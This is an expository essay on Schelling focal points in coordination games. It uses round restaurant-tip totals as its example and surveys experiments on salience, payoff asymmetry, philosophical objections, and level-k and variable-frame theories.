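# Round totals in tipping as focal points: Schelling points in everyday coordination

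## What is a focal point?

A *focal point* is an option on which people converge without communicating, because each expects the others to expect it. For example, a diner in the United States has a bill for $42.30 and regards any tip between 15 and 20 percent as normal. That range contains 212 possible tips in whole cents, from $6.35 to $8.46. The diner leaves $7.70, which brings the total to exactly $50.00. The round total may be a focal point, or the diner may simply like round numbers, which does not require using them to match another person's expectations.

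The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and many writers now call it a "Schelling point". He was studying tacit bargaining, in which two sides have to reach an understanding without negotiating, such as armies trying to keep a war limited or neighbors who are not on speaking terms. He first considered the simpler case in which everyone wants the same thing and the only difficulty is coordinating their actions.

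### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a *coordination game*, each person does best by making the choice that fits the others' choices, and more than one combination of choices fits. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass equally safely if both swerve right or both swerve left.

In Schelling's simplest example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, each name heads or tails without talking to each other. Both win a prize if they name the same side. The table lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second, with 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing.

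| | Ben names heads | Ben names tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann names heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann names tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Suppose both name heads. If Ann alone switches to tails, her payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same goes for Ben, so heads with heads is an equilibrium. Tails with tails is one for the same reason. When one names heads and the other tails, either could gain by switching, so a mismatch is not an equilibrium. A less obvious equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. If either tosses, the other wins half the time whatever they do, so neither can gain by switching.

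The concept rests on an argument that the economist Roger Myerson (2009) lays out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief would undermine itself. In a game with a single equilibrium, this leaves only one possible prediction. When a game has several equilibria, the argument rules out predictions that are not equilibria but does not select among those that are.

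The payoffs in the table don't favor heads either. Swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout leaves every payoff unchanged, so any argument for heads based on payoffs is equally an argument for tails. Most people still pick heads, even though the economist Maarten Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, likewise finds no argument that would make it logically superior.

Myerson recounts that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. They thought that features of a situation that don't affect the payoffs shouldn't affect what a rational player does. Such a rule has to treat heads and tails alike, so Ann and Ben would each toss a coin and win half the time. But when Schelling asked people the same question, 36 named heads and 6 named tails. Two of those 42 people picked at random would match about three times in four.

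The names and descriptions of options, which Schelling called "labels", were already known to influence people. He concluded from results like this one that they *should*, because players who ignore them give up something that would help them both. On this view, a theory of correct play is bad if people who follow it do worse than untrained people. In his example, I should pick a card at random from a deck of 52 if I want to stop you from guessing it, but that is about the worst thing I can do if I want you to guess it. Even a bare table of payoffs has labels once it is printed. If it lists five options in five rows, people can choose the first or the middle row and match more often than the one time in five they would by choosing at random.

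Schelling also replied to theorists who still wanted a rule based on payoffs. He pointed out that any such rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it, which makes the rule look like another focal point.

### The couple in the department store

Schelling's best-known illustration is a man who loses his wife in a department store when the two have not agreed on where to meet. She will go wherever she predicts he will go, and her prediction depends on what she thinks he predicts about her. He therefore has to ask what he would do if he were she, wondering what she would do if she were he, and so on without end.

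The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the regress with a couple named Robert and Liz and a store with four floors. Robert is thinking of going to the second floor, which makes sense only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there too. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will. So Robert needs an expectation about her expectation, then one about her expectation of his expectation, and the same doubt returns at every level. *Common knowledge* that both are heading for the second floor would end the regress. Each would know it, each would know that the other knows it, each would know that the other knows that, and so on.

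This is much more than both of them knowing the same thing. In the encyclopedia's example, every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else has. Then one student says it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows.

The couple in the store have no such announcement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that people use a mental shortcut, an image of something being "out there" in plain view, instead of reasoning through endless layers of thoughts about thoughts. Schelling's answer to the couple's problem is similar. Each looks for a place so obvious that each can be sure the other is sure of it too. In the encyclopedia's example, both love cappuccino and know this about each other, so they may both go to the coffee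 bar. Schelling allows that they might go to the "lost and found" on a whim, or that each might try to work out where they would have agreed to meet had they thought of it beforehand. He claims only that they are much more likely to find each other than if they searched at random.

Schelling got the idea on a road trip. In a February 2005 interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*, he describes driving across the country with two college friends and losing one of them in San Antonio, where a police officer made the car move on while the friend was buying peanut butter and crackers. They found each other after some circling. The three then spent an afternoon thinking separately about where they would meet if it happened again in another city, and compared answers at the campfire. All three had chosen the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could direct you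 to it, and public transportation went there. The same was true of the town hall and the main police station, but the friends were collecting their mail at main post offices along the way, and each knew that the others were too.

### Nine questions and an "unscientific sample"

In the 1950s, while teaching at Yale, Schelling sent out a questionnaire that many students answered. In nine of its questions, all the players had the same interests. He also posed variants in which the players preferred different outcomes, and people often converged in those too.

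| Task | Leading answer | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 to 6 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 7, just ahead of 100, with 13 third | 37 of 41 for these three together |
| Check one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Choose where to meet someone in New York City | Information booth, Grand Central Station | An absolute majority |
| Choose the minute for that meeting | 12 noon | Virtually all |
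| Write a positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which each wins if all name the same | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into piles A and B | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for whoever will win a second ballot | Robinson, who led the first by one vote | 20 of 22 |

Schelling acknowledged that his sample was unscientific. It was small and came largely from the area around one university, and he did not use the controls that experimenters later added. It is still hard to dismiss as a demonstration that people can do better than chance. If people had chosen at random, about 3 of the 41 would have picked any given square of the grid, but 24 chose the same corner. Most of the others picked squares on the diagonal that runs down from it.

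The success rates vary a lot, though, and retellings tend to understate the variation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for their shared Nobel prize, says that a majority chose the number 1. Schelling's own count was two-fifths, which is a plurality but leaves most pairs of players without a prize.

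Two of the questions concern amounts of money, so they are closest to the diner's problem. In the first, everyone gained more by matching on a larger sum, but there is no largest sum, so the payoffs could not single out one answer. All but 3 of the 41 answers were powers of ten. Two of the exceptions were $64 and $64,000, both catchphrases from quiz shows of the period. Respondents agreed almost completely on the kind of number to name, but much less on which one. Only 12 named a million, so the chance that two people picked at random from the 41 both did is about 8 percent.

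Players agreed far more often on the $100 question. There are 101 ways to divide $100 into two piles in whole dollars, yet 36 of 41 players divided it equally. Fairness had little to do with this, because nobody was to receive either pile; each player won $100 if the two divisions matched and nothing if they did not. Since an even split is both equal and round, we cannot tell from this result how much each feature influenced the players.

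For the diner, the most useful result may be one that Schelling mentions later in the book. When people are asked just to pick a number, they choose 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, among others. When they are asked to pick the number that others will pick, and those others are trying to do the same, they choose 1 more often than any other number. A player who wants to match knows that people have many favorite numbers, so he looks for one that is indisputably special, and 1 is the smallest positive whole number. By the same reasoning, the fact that a diner would choose $50.00 with nobody else in mind does not show that the amount helps anyone to coordinate. The sum-of-money question had no such comparison, so the powers of ten could reflect a habit, a calculation about the other players, or both.

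### Prominence, uniqueness and the people involved

The first trait Schelling names in the winning answers is prominence, or conspicuousness. Later writers usually call it *salience*, the quality of standing out from the alternatives. An option can be salient to one person and go unnoticed by another, so it is a focal point only if each person can count on the others to find it salient too.

Schelling thought uniqueness was just as essential. The couple cannot meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several. To test this, he gave people maps and asked them to imagine that they had parachuted into the area and had to find a partner with the same map. They went to the crossroads when the map had many houses and a single crossroads, and most went to the house when it had many crossroads and one house. On one map of the second kind, 11 people chose the house and would all have met, while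 4 chose crossroads, each a different one. A house may well be more noticeable than a crossroads, but partners who choose among three equally prominent houses have only one chance in three of meeting, and anyone who notices this has a reason to look for something else. The diner's round total has a milder version of the problem, since $49.00 is also a whole number of dollars within the acceptable range.

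Sometimes a trivial detail is enough to create a focal point. In the ballot question, Robinson had 29 votes and Jones 28. Schelling wrote another version in which the two were tied, meaning to show how hard coordination becomes when nothing separates the leaders. But 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier on the list.

Schelling remarked that poets may do better than logicians at such games. A player can use logic to choose the smallest number, but only after thinking to look for the smallest. That idea may come from precedent, symmetry, an accident of layout, or what the players know about each other. What they know about each other matters a great deal. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to its center. On an irregular plain, only a mathematician would expect to find a partner at the center of gravity, and only if the partner were a mathematician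 too.

Grand Central Station is the clearest case. Schelling suspected even in 1960 that the answer reflected where his respondents lived, which was New Haven, Connecticut. He explained why to Steelman 45 years later. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, so couples often met in New York for dates. Their trains all came in at Grand Central, and they met at the information desk. He thought most people would still easily settle on the Eiffel Tower in Paris. But when he put the New York question to students in later years, they "almost never" chose Grand Central.

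## How well do people coordinate without talking?

Schelling put most of his questions only to people who were trying to match one another, so their answers alone can't show whether trying makes a difference. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who were trying with people who weren't, using open-ended tasks such as naming a flower or writing down a year. One group of 88 people could answer however they wished. The 90 people in the other group were each told to try to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room, and they earned money if they matched.

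According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many people who were free to give any answer named their birth year when asked for a year and their home town when asked for an English city. Most of those trying to match answers wrote 1990, then the current year, and London.

### The coordination index

Mehta and colleagues measured success with a *coordination index*, the chance that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. This is more reliable than counting how many actual pairs matched, because that count depends on how the random pairing happened to fall. If n people answer, and m₁ of them give one answer, m₂ another, and so on, the index is

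c = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

In Schelling's heads-or-tails question, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. There are 42 × 41 = 1,722 ways to draw one person and then another. Both people said heads in 36 × 35 = 1,260 of these, and both said tails in 6 × 5 = 30. The index, which is the chance that the two people gave the same answer, is therefore 1,290 / 1,722, or about 0.75. If everyone had tossed a coin, it would have been about 0.5. To compare tasks that offer different numbers of options, researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1. Schelling's split scores 1.5.

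The table lists the most common answers in the 1994 experiment, as reproduced in Geurts's lecture *Common salience* (2015). The chances of a match are approximate because the lecture omits the rarer answers.

| Task | Common free answers | Common answers when matching | Chance of a match, free | Chance of a match, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14% | Rose 67%, daisy 13% | about 17% | about 46% |
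| Write a year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11% | under 5% | about 39% |
| Write a color | Blue 39%, red 33% | Red 59%, blue 28% | about 27% | about 42% |
| Write a positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% | under 5% | about 21% |

People who were trying to match each other did so more often on all four tasks than people who answered freely, and they often did it by not choosing the free group's most popular answer. Blue was the most common color in the free group, but most of the matching group wrote red. The number 1 rose from under 5 percent of free answers to 40 percent of matching ones, while the share choosing 7, the most popular free answer, hardly changed. The same shift toward 1 that Schelling had seen appears here in a controlled comparison.

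The index alone can't separate coordination from shared taste, because two people who simply wrote down a color would have matched about a quarter of the time. The evidence of coordination is the gap between the group that tried to match and the group that didn't. Restaurant receipts don't allow this comparison.

The table contains a little evidence about round numbers. The share of people writing 10 rose from 6 to 13 percent, and the share writing the year 2000 rose from 7 to 11 percent. Each change amounts to only a handful of people, and in both tasks far more people chose a number that was special for some other reason.

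### Choosing from a list

A diner has a limited range of acceptable tips, whereas people asked to name a flower can name any they know. *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) reports that people matched more often when they could name anything than when they chose from a list, even though a short list leaves fewer ways to miss. The researchers, who included Sugden, identified the rules people used to single out an answer. Each rule would have produced more matches on the lists if everyone had followed it, but people switched to different rules when given a list.

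Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran list games in Amsterdam and Nottingham with about 50 participants. The instructions were to simply pick an option, to guess what another person had picked, or to coordinate with someone who was also trying to coordinate. A guesser needs only an idea of what other people like, while a coordinator can settle on an option that nobody likes if the partner sees the same reason to choose it.

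The Dutch players used the odd one out to coordinate. One of their lists was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where Mannheim is the only city that is not a capital. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports that only 17 percent guessed that the other person had picked Mannheim, yet 44 percent chose it when they were trying to coordinate. The English players had a similar list of Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, but they ignored Calais and chose the favorite, Paris, which drew 51 percent of the guesses and 61 percent of the attempts to coordinate. Both groups coordinated fairly well, but an Amsterdam player paired with a Nottingham player might have had trouble.

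Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less impressed by people's ability to coordinate without talking. They gave undergraduates in San Diego cards with the names of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and paid both members of a pair $5 each if they chose the same card. The players shuffled their cards first, so nobody could rely on choosing the first one. To test whether people could see that the Chinese city was the odd one out, they paid a separate group for picking the card that did not belong with the others.

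| Cards | Chose the city when coordinating | Chance of a match when coordinating | Chose the city when looking for the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% |

When players had to match a partner's choice among two obscure presidents and the city of Tianjin, most chose Tianjin. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, players matched no more often than the one time in three expected from random choice. They could see that the city was different, since people asked to find the difference did so easily. But Lincoln and Washington each looked like a plausible choice for the partner, and players had no way to decide between them.

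I find this list experiment the most worrying for a theory of round totals. A focal point can fail because other options are also noticeable, even when it is the only one of its kind. A $50.00 total may be the only multiple of ten dollars within the diner's range, but an exact 20 percent tip and an $8.00 tip also stand out.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, January 2026) compares the answers of more than 20 language models with those of the human players on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The models agreed with one another more than people did when the instruction was just to pick, but their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer more often depended on cultural knowledge. Asking the models for the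 option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above, while giving them more room to reason did not help. Their best result, on picking, is weak evidence of coordination because nobody is trying to match under that instruction.

### When the players want different outcomes

In all of these games, the players did not care which answer they matched on. Schelling also tested games in which they did, since those are closer to bargaining. In one, A and B each name heads or tails. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's position.

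The B players who chose heads settled for the smaller prize, but heads was their better choice. Against those A players, it was worth an average of $1.45 to B (16/22 of $2), compared with $0.82 for tails (6/22 of $3). Schelling wrote that "the need for agreement overrules the potential disagreement." If everyone had held out for $3, all the A players would have chosen heads, all the B players would have chosen tails, and nobody would have won anything.

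The gains were unequal, though. An A and a B drawn at random from his respondents would match about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both tossed coins. On average the A player would get $1.66 and the B player $1.25. Each would expect $1.25 from tossing coins, so nearly all of the benefit went to the A player, whom the focal point happened to favor.

In another game, two people with incomes of $150 and $100 must pay a total of $25 in tax. Each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares add up to at least $25, each pays what he wrote. If they fall short, each pays the full $25. Schelling's respondents tended to settle on $15 and $10, in proportion to the incomes. When he gave other people the same problem with more details, such as the taxpayers' family sizes and spending habits, their answers concentrated on an equal split. The extra details made income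 only one of several possible grounds for dividing the tax, so people chose the simplest rule.

He also had pairs of people each claim a share of $100. Both would receive their claims if the total was no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99, apparently to protect themselves a little against a greedy partner. As with the two piles of $100, the popular answer was both an equal split and a round number, so this game doesn't isolate the effect of roundness either.

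### How ten cents can spoil a focal point

Schelling had few respondents, and they played for imaginary money. The best-known challenge to his optimism is *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich. Its *Web Appendix* reproduces the instructions given to participants, which include an imaginary meeting in Chicago. Two people choose between the Sears Tower, which was famous, and the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each gets $100 if they meet at either building. In the other, one person gets $110 and the partner $100 if they meet at the Sears Tower, and the amounts are reversed at the AT&T Building.

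The experimenters also ran a simpler game for real money. Two anonymous classmates each chose X or Y and won only if they chose the same letter. When matching on either letter paid each player $5, X was the more salient choice. The experimenters then made X pay slightly more to one player and Y slightly more to the other.

In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, Van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated the game with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using an experimental currency worth 0.40 euros per unit. When players have different roles, the index becomes the chance that a random player in one role matches a random player in the other.

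| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Match rate, Crawford and colleagues | Match rate, van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 5.10 and 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 | 47% | 50% |

A payoff difference of ten cents was enough to lower the match rate to 50 percent or below, and in the original experiment it lowered the rate more than a difference of five dollars did. When the difference was ten cents, 78 percent of the players who would earn more from Y chose X, and 72 percent of those who would earn more from X chose Y. Most people on both sides chose the letter that favored their partner, so they failed to match. When the difference was a dollar, most people on both sides chose the letter that favored themselves, and again they failed to match.

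Van Elten and Penczynski could see more of the reasoning because they had students play in teams of two. Before the team chose, each student wrote a message to persuade their teammate, and three research assistants separately classified the reasoning in the messages. When the payoffs were equal, nearly all of the students who thought about how the other team would choose mentioned the letters themselves, usually X. When the payoffs differed, about one in ten did, and the rest were thinking about money. One student wrote, "Ok, for 4ct one can also give in," and expected the other team to think so too.

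Van Elten and Penczynski also repeated, with less success, another of Crawford and colleagues' games, in which players choose one slice of a pie cut in three, with one slice standing out by its color and position. When all the slices paid the same, players matched 89 percent of the time in the original but only 44 percent in the new version. For technical reasons, the new version labeled the slices with a dollar sign, a hash and a paragraph sign, and 37 percent of the students chose the dollar slice. Few of them mentioned money in their messages, and the experimenters doubt that the symbol explains the main results. Still, it gave players a second noticeable option, the same problem faced by the players with Lincoln and Washington on their cards.

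Ten cents is small compared with the differences between acceptable tips. The diner's $7.70 tip is 30 cents less than a round $8.00. If a diner and a server were playing a game like Crawford's, a difference of that size might distract both of them from the round total.

### Why the results point in different directions

Schelling's heads-or-tails result and the later experiments can both be right. His match rate also fell when the prizes became unequal, from about 75 percent to about 58 percent. Crawford and colleagues found the same 17-point drop for their largest difference in payoffs. Schelling focused on the fact that his players still did better than coin tossing, while Crawford and colleagues focused on the size of the drop. The remaining disagreement could partly be chance, since only 44 people played Schelling's unequal game. The labels also differed, since "heads" comes first in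 a familiar phrase, while there is less reason to prefer X to Y.

In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) tested whether a stronger label still helps people coordinate when their interests conflict. They showed 210 people at the University of East Anglia a pie with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white ones. The more white slices, the more the red one stands out. Each person saw only one size of pie. When payoffs were unequal, the red slice paid more to one player and one particular white slice paid more to the other. The table shows the chance that two players chose the same slice.

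| Payoffs on the red slice | Payoffs on the special white slice | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | £10 and £10 | 58% | 71% | 84% | 85% |
| £10.10 and £10 | £10 and £10.10 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 61% |
| £15 and £6 | £6 and £15 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| £10 and £10 | £11 and £11 | 93% | 68% | 57% | 59% |

Making the red slice more obvious improved coordination, with and without conflict. On the pie with eleven slices, people matched 57 percent of the time when the payoffs were £15 and £6, and 85 percent of the time when the payoffs were equal, so conflict still reduced coordination. According to Rojo Arjona and colleagues, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) changed the size of the stakes and still got results like Crawford's, while Penczynski and colleagues (2021) increased coordination by making the players' common interest conspicuous but did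 not remove the effect of conflict.

The last row of the table shows that making one option more salient can reduce coordination when the payoffs already favor another. One white slice paid both players more than any other, so they should all have chosen it, and with two slices nearly all of them did. As the red slice became more eye-catching, more people chose it, and the match rate fell from 93 to 59 percent.

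Experience matters too. In a second experiment, 98 people each saw all four pies. On the pie with two slices, when the payoffs differed by only ten pence, 85 percent chose red, compared with 54 percent of the people who had seen no other pie. Results in the two experiments were similar at first and then diverged. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that people noticed on the larger pies that color could help them match, and then used it on the smaller ones, where it was less obvious. Nobody learned until the end whether they had matched, so rewards can't have taught them to use color.

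The rules of the game also matter. In all of these matching games, players who fail to match their partner's choice lose everything. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) used a more forgiving game, in which discs worth money lie on a table between the two players' bases. Each player silently claims discs, and both get what they claimed unless they have claimed the same one. Players may claim any disc, but taking the ones on their own side is an obvious way to divide them. Conflict of interest harmed coordination here too, though less than in Crawford's games, probably because a cautious player can leave a disputed disc alone and still keep the others. Schelling's respondent who claimed $49.99 similarly gave up a penny for safety.

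In a later version (2014), the same four economists gave players 90 seconds to negotiate by computer over who would take which discs. If both players were still claiming the same disc at the end, neither got anything. In many games the players ignored the layout, and both held on to the most valuable disc until one of them gave up just before the deadline. But the layout sometimes still served as a focal point. In one game where it favored the left-hand player, that player earned an average of 10 percent more than the right-hand player over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association.

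Isoni and colleagues found that players usually agreed on a division that left no money unclaimed and was as equal as possible, even when the positions of the discs suggested a different one. When two divisions were equally good by those standards, players often used the positions to choose between them.

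## Why does standing out give anyone a reason to choose an option?

People match more often when one option stands out, but it is hard to say what reason they have for choosing it. Suppose Ann and Ben must name the same side of a coin, and both know that heads is the more obvious answer. Each should name heads if the other will, so they face the same regress as Schelling's couple in the department store.

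The philosopher David Lewis took up Schelling's experiments in *Convention* (1969). He described a salient combination of choices as one that is unique in some way that the players will notice, expect each other to notice, and so on. The combination could even be uniquely bad. The description fits what people choose, but a player who knows that heads is salient in this sense still doesn't know what the other player will do.

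### Gilbert's objection

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that standing out gives a perfectly rational person no reason to choose an option. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. He announces to both that they will go free if they press the same color at 12:15 and die if they don't. He then turns on the radio, and they hear that the president is having a birthday party where the tablecloths, clothes and food are all red. Red now stands out for both of them, and this is common knowledge.

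Gilbert assumes that Sally and Joe reason perfectly and want to live, and that this is common knowledge too. They know nothing about how people usually behave in such a situation. Sally can see that she should press red if Joe does. To find out whether he will, she imagines his reasoning, and finds that he should press red if she does. Repeating this reasoning doesn't help her. Thinking in probabilities doesn't help either, because she would still need a reason to think that Joe is more likely to press red than blue.

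Gilbert accepts that if Sally knows people tend to choose what stands out, she has a reason to do the same. But that reason depends on a fact about human behavior, and Gilbert wanted to know whether reasoning alone could produce that behavior. To separate the two, she changes the broadcast so that the announcer says Sally and Joe are both phobic about red and will do anything to avoid it. Red stands out more than any other color, but it is the button each should least expect the other to press.

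Gilbert also answers Jane Heal, who thought that salience does supply a reason. Heal had argued that choosing the salient option is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that Sally and Joe would coordinate just as well if they both pressed blue. Pressing red is more reliable only if people tend to press it, and Heal had claimed that the players need not assume that.

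David Gauthier suggests that the players see themselves as having two options: choose red, the color that stands out, or press a button at random. If both choose red, they are certain to match. If either presses at random, they match one time in four. So choosing red is better if the other player chooses red, and no worse if the other player presses at random. But Sally has a reason to see the problem this way only if Joe will too. If both had narrowed their options to blue and random, they would have had the same reason to choose blue.

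The same answer applies to Schelling's complaint that theorists do worse than untrained people. Everyone would gain if everyone followed the salient option, but Sally following it doesn't make Joe follow it. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert extended the objection to cases where one outcome is better for everybody, and suggested that people may need commitments like those that agreements create before they can rationally expect anything of each other.

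### What could start the chain?

Lewis explained how the chain could start without an agreement. If Sally believes that Joe will choose the salient option when he has no stronger reason to choose another, she has a good reason to press red. Joe may believe the same about her and press red for the same reason, so they can coordinate even if neither has the tendency that the other imagines. Gilbert found this possible but disturbing, since each person would be acting on reason while thinking that everyone else was acting on impulse. In an informal experiment she ran, one participant explained his choice by everyone else's "suggestibility".

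She thought it more plausible that people feel a pull toward what stands out. They know that others feel it too, so they see no reason to resist. Evolution could have favored such a pull, because it is useful to anyone whose companions share it. People may then mistake the pull for a reason and feel that they ought to choose the salient option.

Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, objects that a rational person would not act on the pull of a salient option, even when it leads to the right choice. Suppose you and I want to have lunch together and have always gone to McDonald's. If I feel drawn there but learn that you are going to Wendy's this time, I should go to Wendy's. If I have lost the urge to go to McDonald's but know that you still have it, I should go to McDonald's. In both cases, my choice should depend only on what I believe about you.

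Schönherr goes further, arguing that once I have a belief about where you expect me to go, I should predict your choice from that belief alone and ignore whatever made McDonald's stand out. But if you reason the same way, you ignore it too, and neither of us has a basis for choosing. He concludes that a player may rely on salience only while she suspends judgment about what the other expects her to do. This seems too strong. If I think you expect me at McDonald's because we have always gone there, my belief depends on our history, and it is hard to see how holding it could make that history irrelevant. His examples are more convincing when the belief has another source, such as a message telling you that I will be at Wendy's.

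### Levels of reasoning

Gilbert's loop arises because Sally and Joe are equally good reasoners and know it. Economists have broken it by assuming that people reason to different depths, or at least believe they do. In *cognitive hierarchy theory*, a level-0 player doesn't think about the partner and chooses whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses what that partner is most likely to choose. A level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 partners, and so on.

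For example, in the 1994 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, 39 percent of the people who freely named a color said blue and 33 percent said red. If those answers show what level-0 players do, a level-1 player should say blue. A level-2 player who thinks that half of all partners are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects about 70 percent to say blue, and so says blue more confidently. A small difference in popularity leads to near agreement without anyone having to solve an endless regress. As in Lewis's version, this works even if there are no level-0 players, as long as the others believe there are.

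Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of salience. An option has *primary salience* for a person if it comes to mind without any thought of matching. It has *secondary salience* if the person expects it to have primary salience for the partner. It has *Schelling salience* if it follows from a rule that occurs to people who are trying to match, such as "take the smallest number" or "take the odd one out". Someone whose own favorite number is 12 may guess that most people favor 7, but still write 1 to match a partner because 1 is the first positive number.

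Cognitive hierarchy theory, which uses only primary and secondary salience, predicts that people trying to match on the color question will write blue, but most of them wrote red. Its defenders can reply that players wrongly guessed that red was other people's favorite. To test that reply, an experimenter has to ask people for their guesses as well as their choices.

The theory also does not explain level 0. It assumes that one color comes to mind more often than another, and a theorist with no independent measure of this can fit almost any result by choosing a suitable level 0.

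### Variable frame theory

The economist Michael Bacharach supposed that a player facing ten blocks can choose a particular one only by picking it out in some way, usually with a description such as "the yellow one". She therefore may not have the ten options that game theorists usually assume. The descriptions available to her depend on her *frame*, the characteristics she is paying attention to. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl 1997) explains the idea with bottles instead of blocks.

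Suppose that nine blocks are cubes and one is a pyramid. Two players win if they choose the same block. A player who doesn't notice the shapes can only pick a block at random. A player who notices them can also take the pyramid or pick a cube at random. If both players notice the shapes, their chances of a match are as follows.

| | Partner takes the pyramid | Partner picks a cube | Partner picks any block |
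|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the pyramid** | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |
| **Pick a cube** | 0 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| **Pick any block** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

In practice a player can't be sure that the partner has noticed the shapes. Let *v* be the probability that the partner has, and suppose that a partner who notices takes the pyramid. With probability 1 − *v* the partner sees only ten blocks and picks one at random, which will be the pyramid one time in ten. Taking the pyramid therefore produces a match with probability

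*v* + (1 − *v*)/10

Picking a block at random produces a match with probability 1/10, whatever the partner does. Taking the pyramid instead has an advantage of 0.9*v*, which is positive whenever there is any chance that the partner has noticed it.

| Probability that the partner notices (*v*) | Chance of a match with the pyramid | Chance of a match at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
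| 0.5 | 55% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

A player nearly doubles her chances of matching her partner by choosing the pyramid, even if she thinks only one partner in ten would notice it. Choosing it doesn't hurt her chances with a partner who hasn't noticed the shapes, because that partner can't be trying to avoid it. Similarly, a diner who thinks in totals can match only someone else who looks at the total.

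This partly answers Gilbert. Bacharach's players don't have to decide to ignore most of their options, as Gauthier's did, because they never had those options. If Sally thinks only of "the color on the radio" and "any color", she can't ask why she shouldn't press blue.

The calculation assumed, however, that a partner who notices the pyramid will take it. If such partners picked a cube instead, a player who noticed the pyramid should pick a cube too, and they would match at most one time in nine. Both patterns are Nash equilibria. To rule out the worse one, Bacharach adds the principle of *payoff dominance*, that players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone over one that is worse. Gilbert (1990) denies that reason alone can guarantee this choice. Bacharach and Stahl concede that nobody has given a compelling argument for the principle, and that in experiments where the players'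 interests partly conflict, people often prefer a safer option.

Another principle, Bacharach's *symmetry disqualification*, applies when the blocks differ in more than one way. If each of the ten blocks also has its own color, "the green one" describes a single block just as "the pyramid" does. The principle excludes options that belong to groups of equal size within one way of sorting. Sorting by color gives ten groups of one, so it rules out choosing by color. Sorting by shape gives a group of one and a group of nine, so the pyramid is still a candidate.

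Gneezy and Rottenstreich's Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai cards are hard to reconcile with this principle. Sorted by name, the cards are three groups of one, which the principle rules out. Sorted by kind, they are one city and two presidents, so players should choose the city, but most did not. Bacharach and Stahl's theory may explain this, because it depends on what people pay attention to, and players may be able to see a difference without thinking about it when they choose. But that makes *v* hard to determine. People asked for the odd one out found the city easily, so the theory can explain the failure only if asking people to coordinate drew their attention away from the difference between the city and the presidents.

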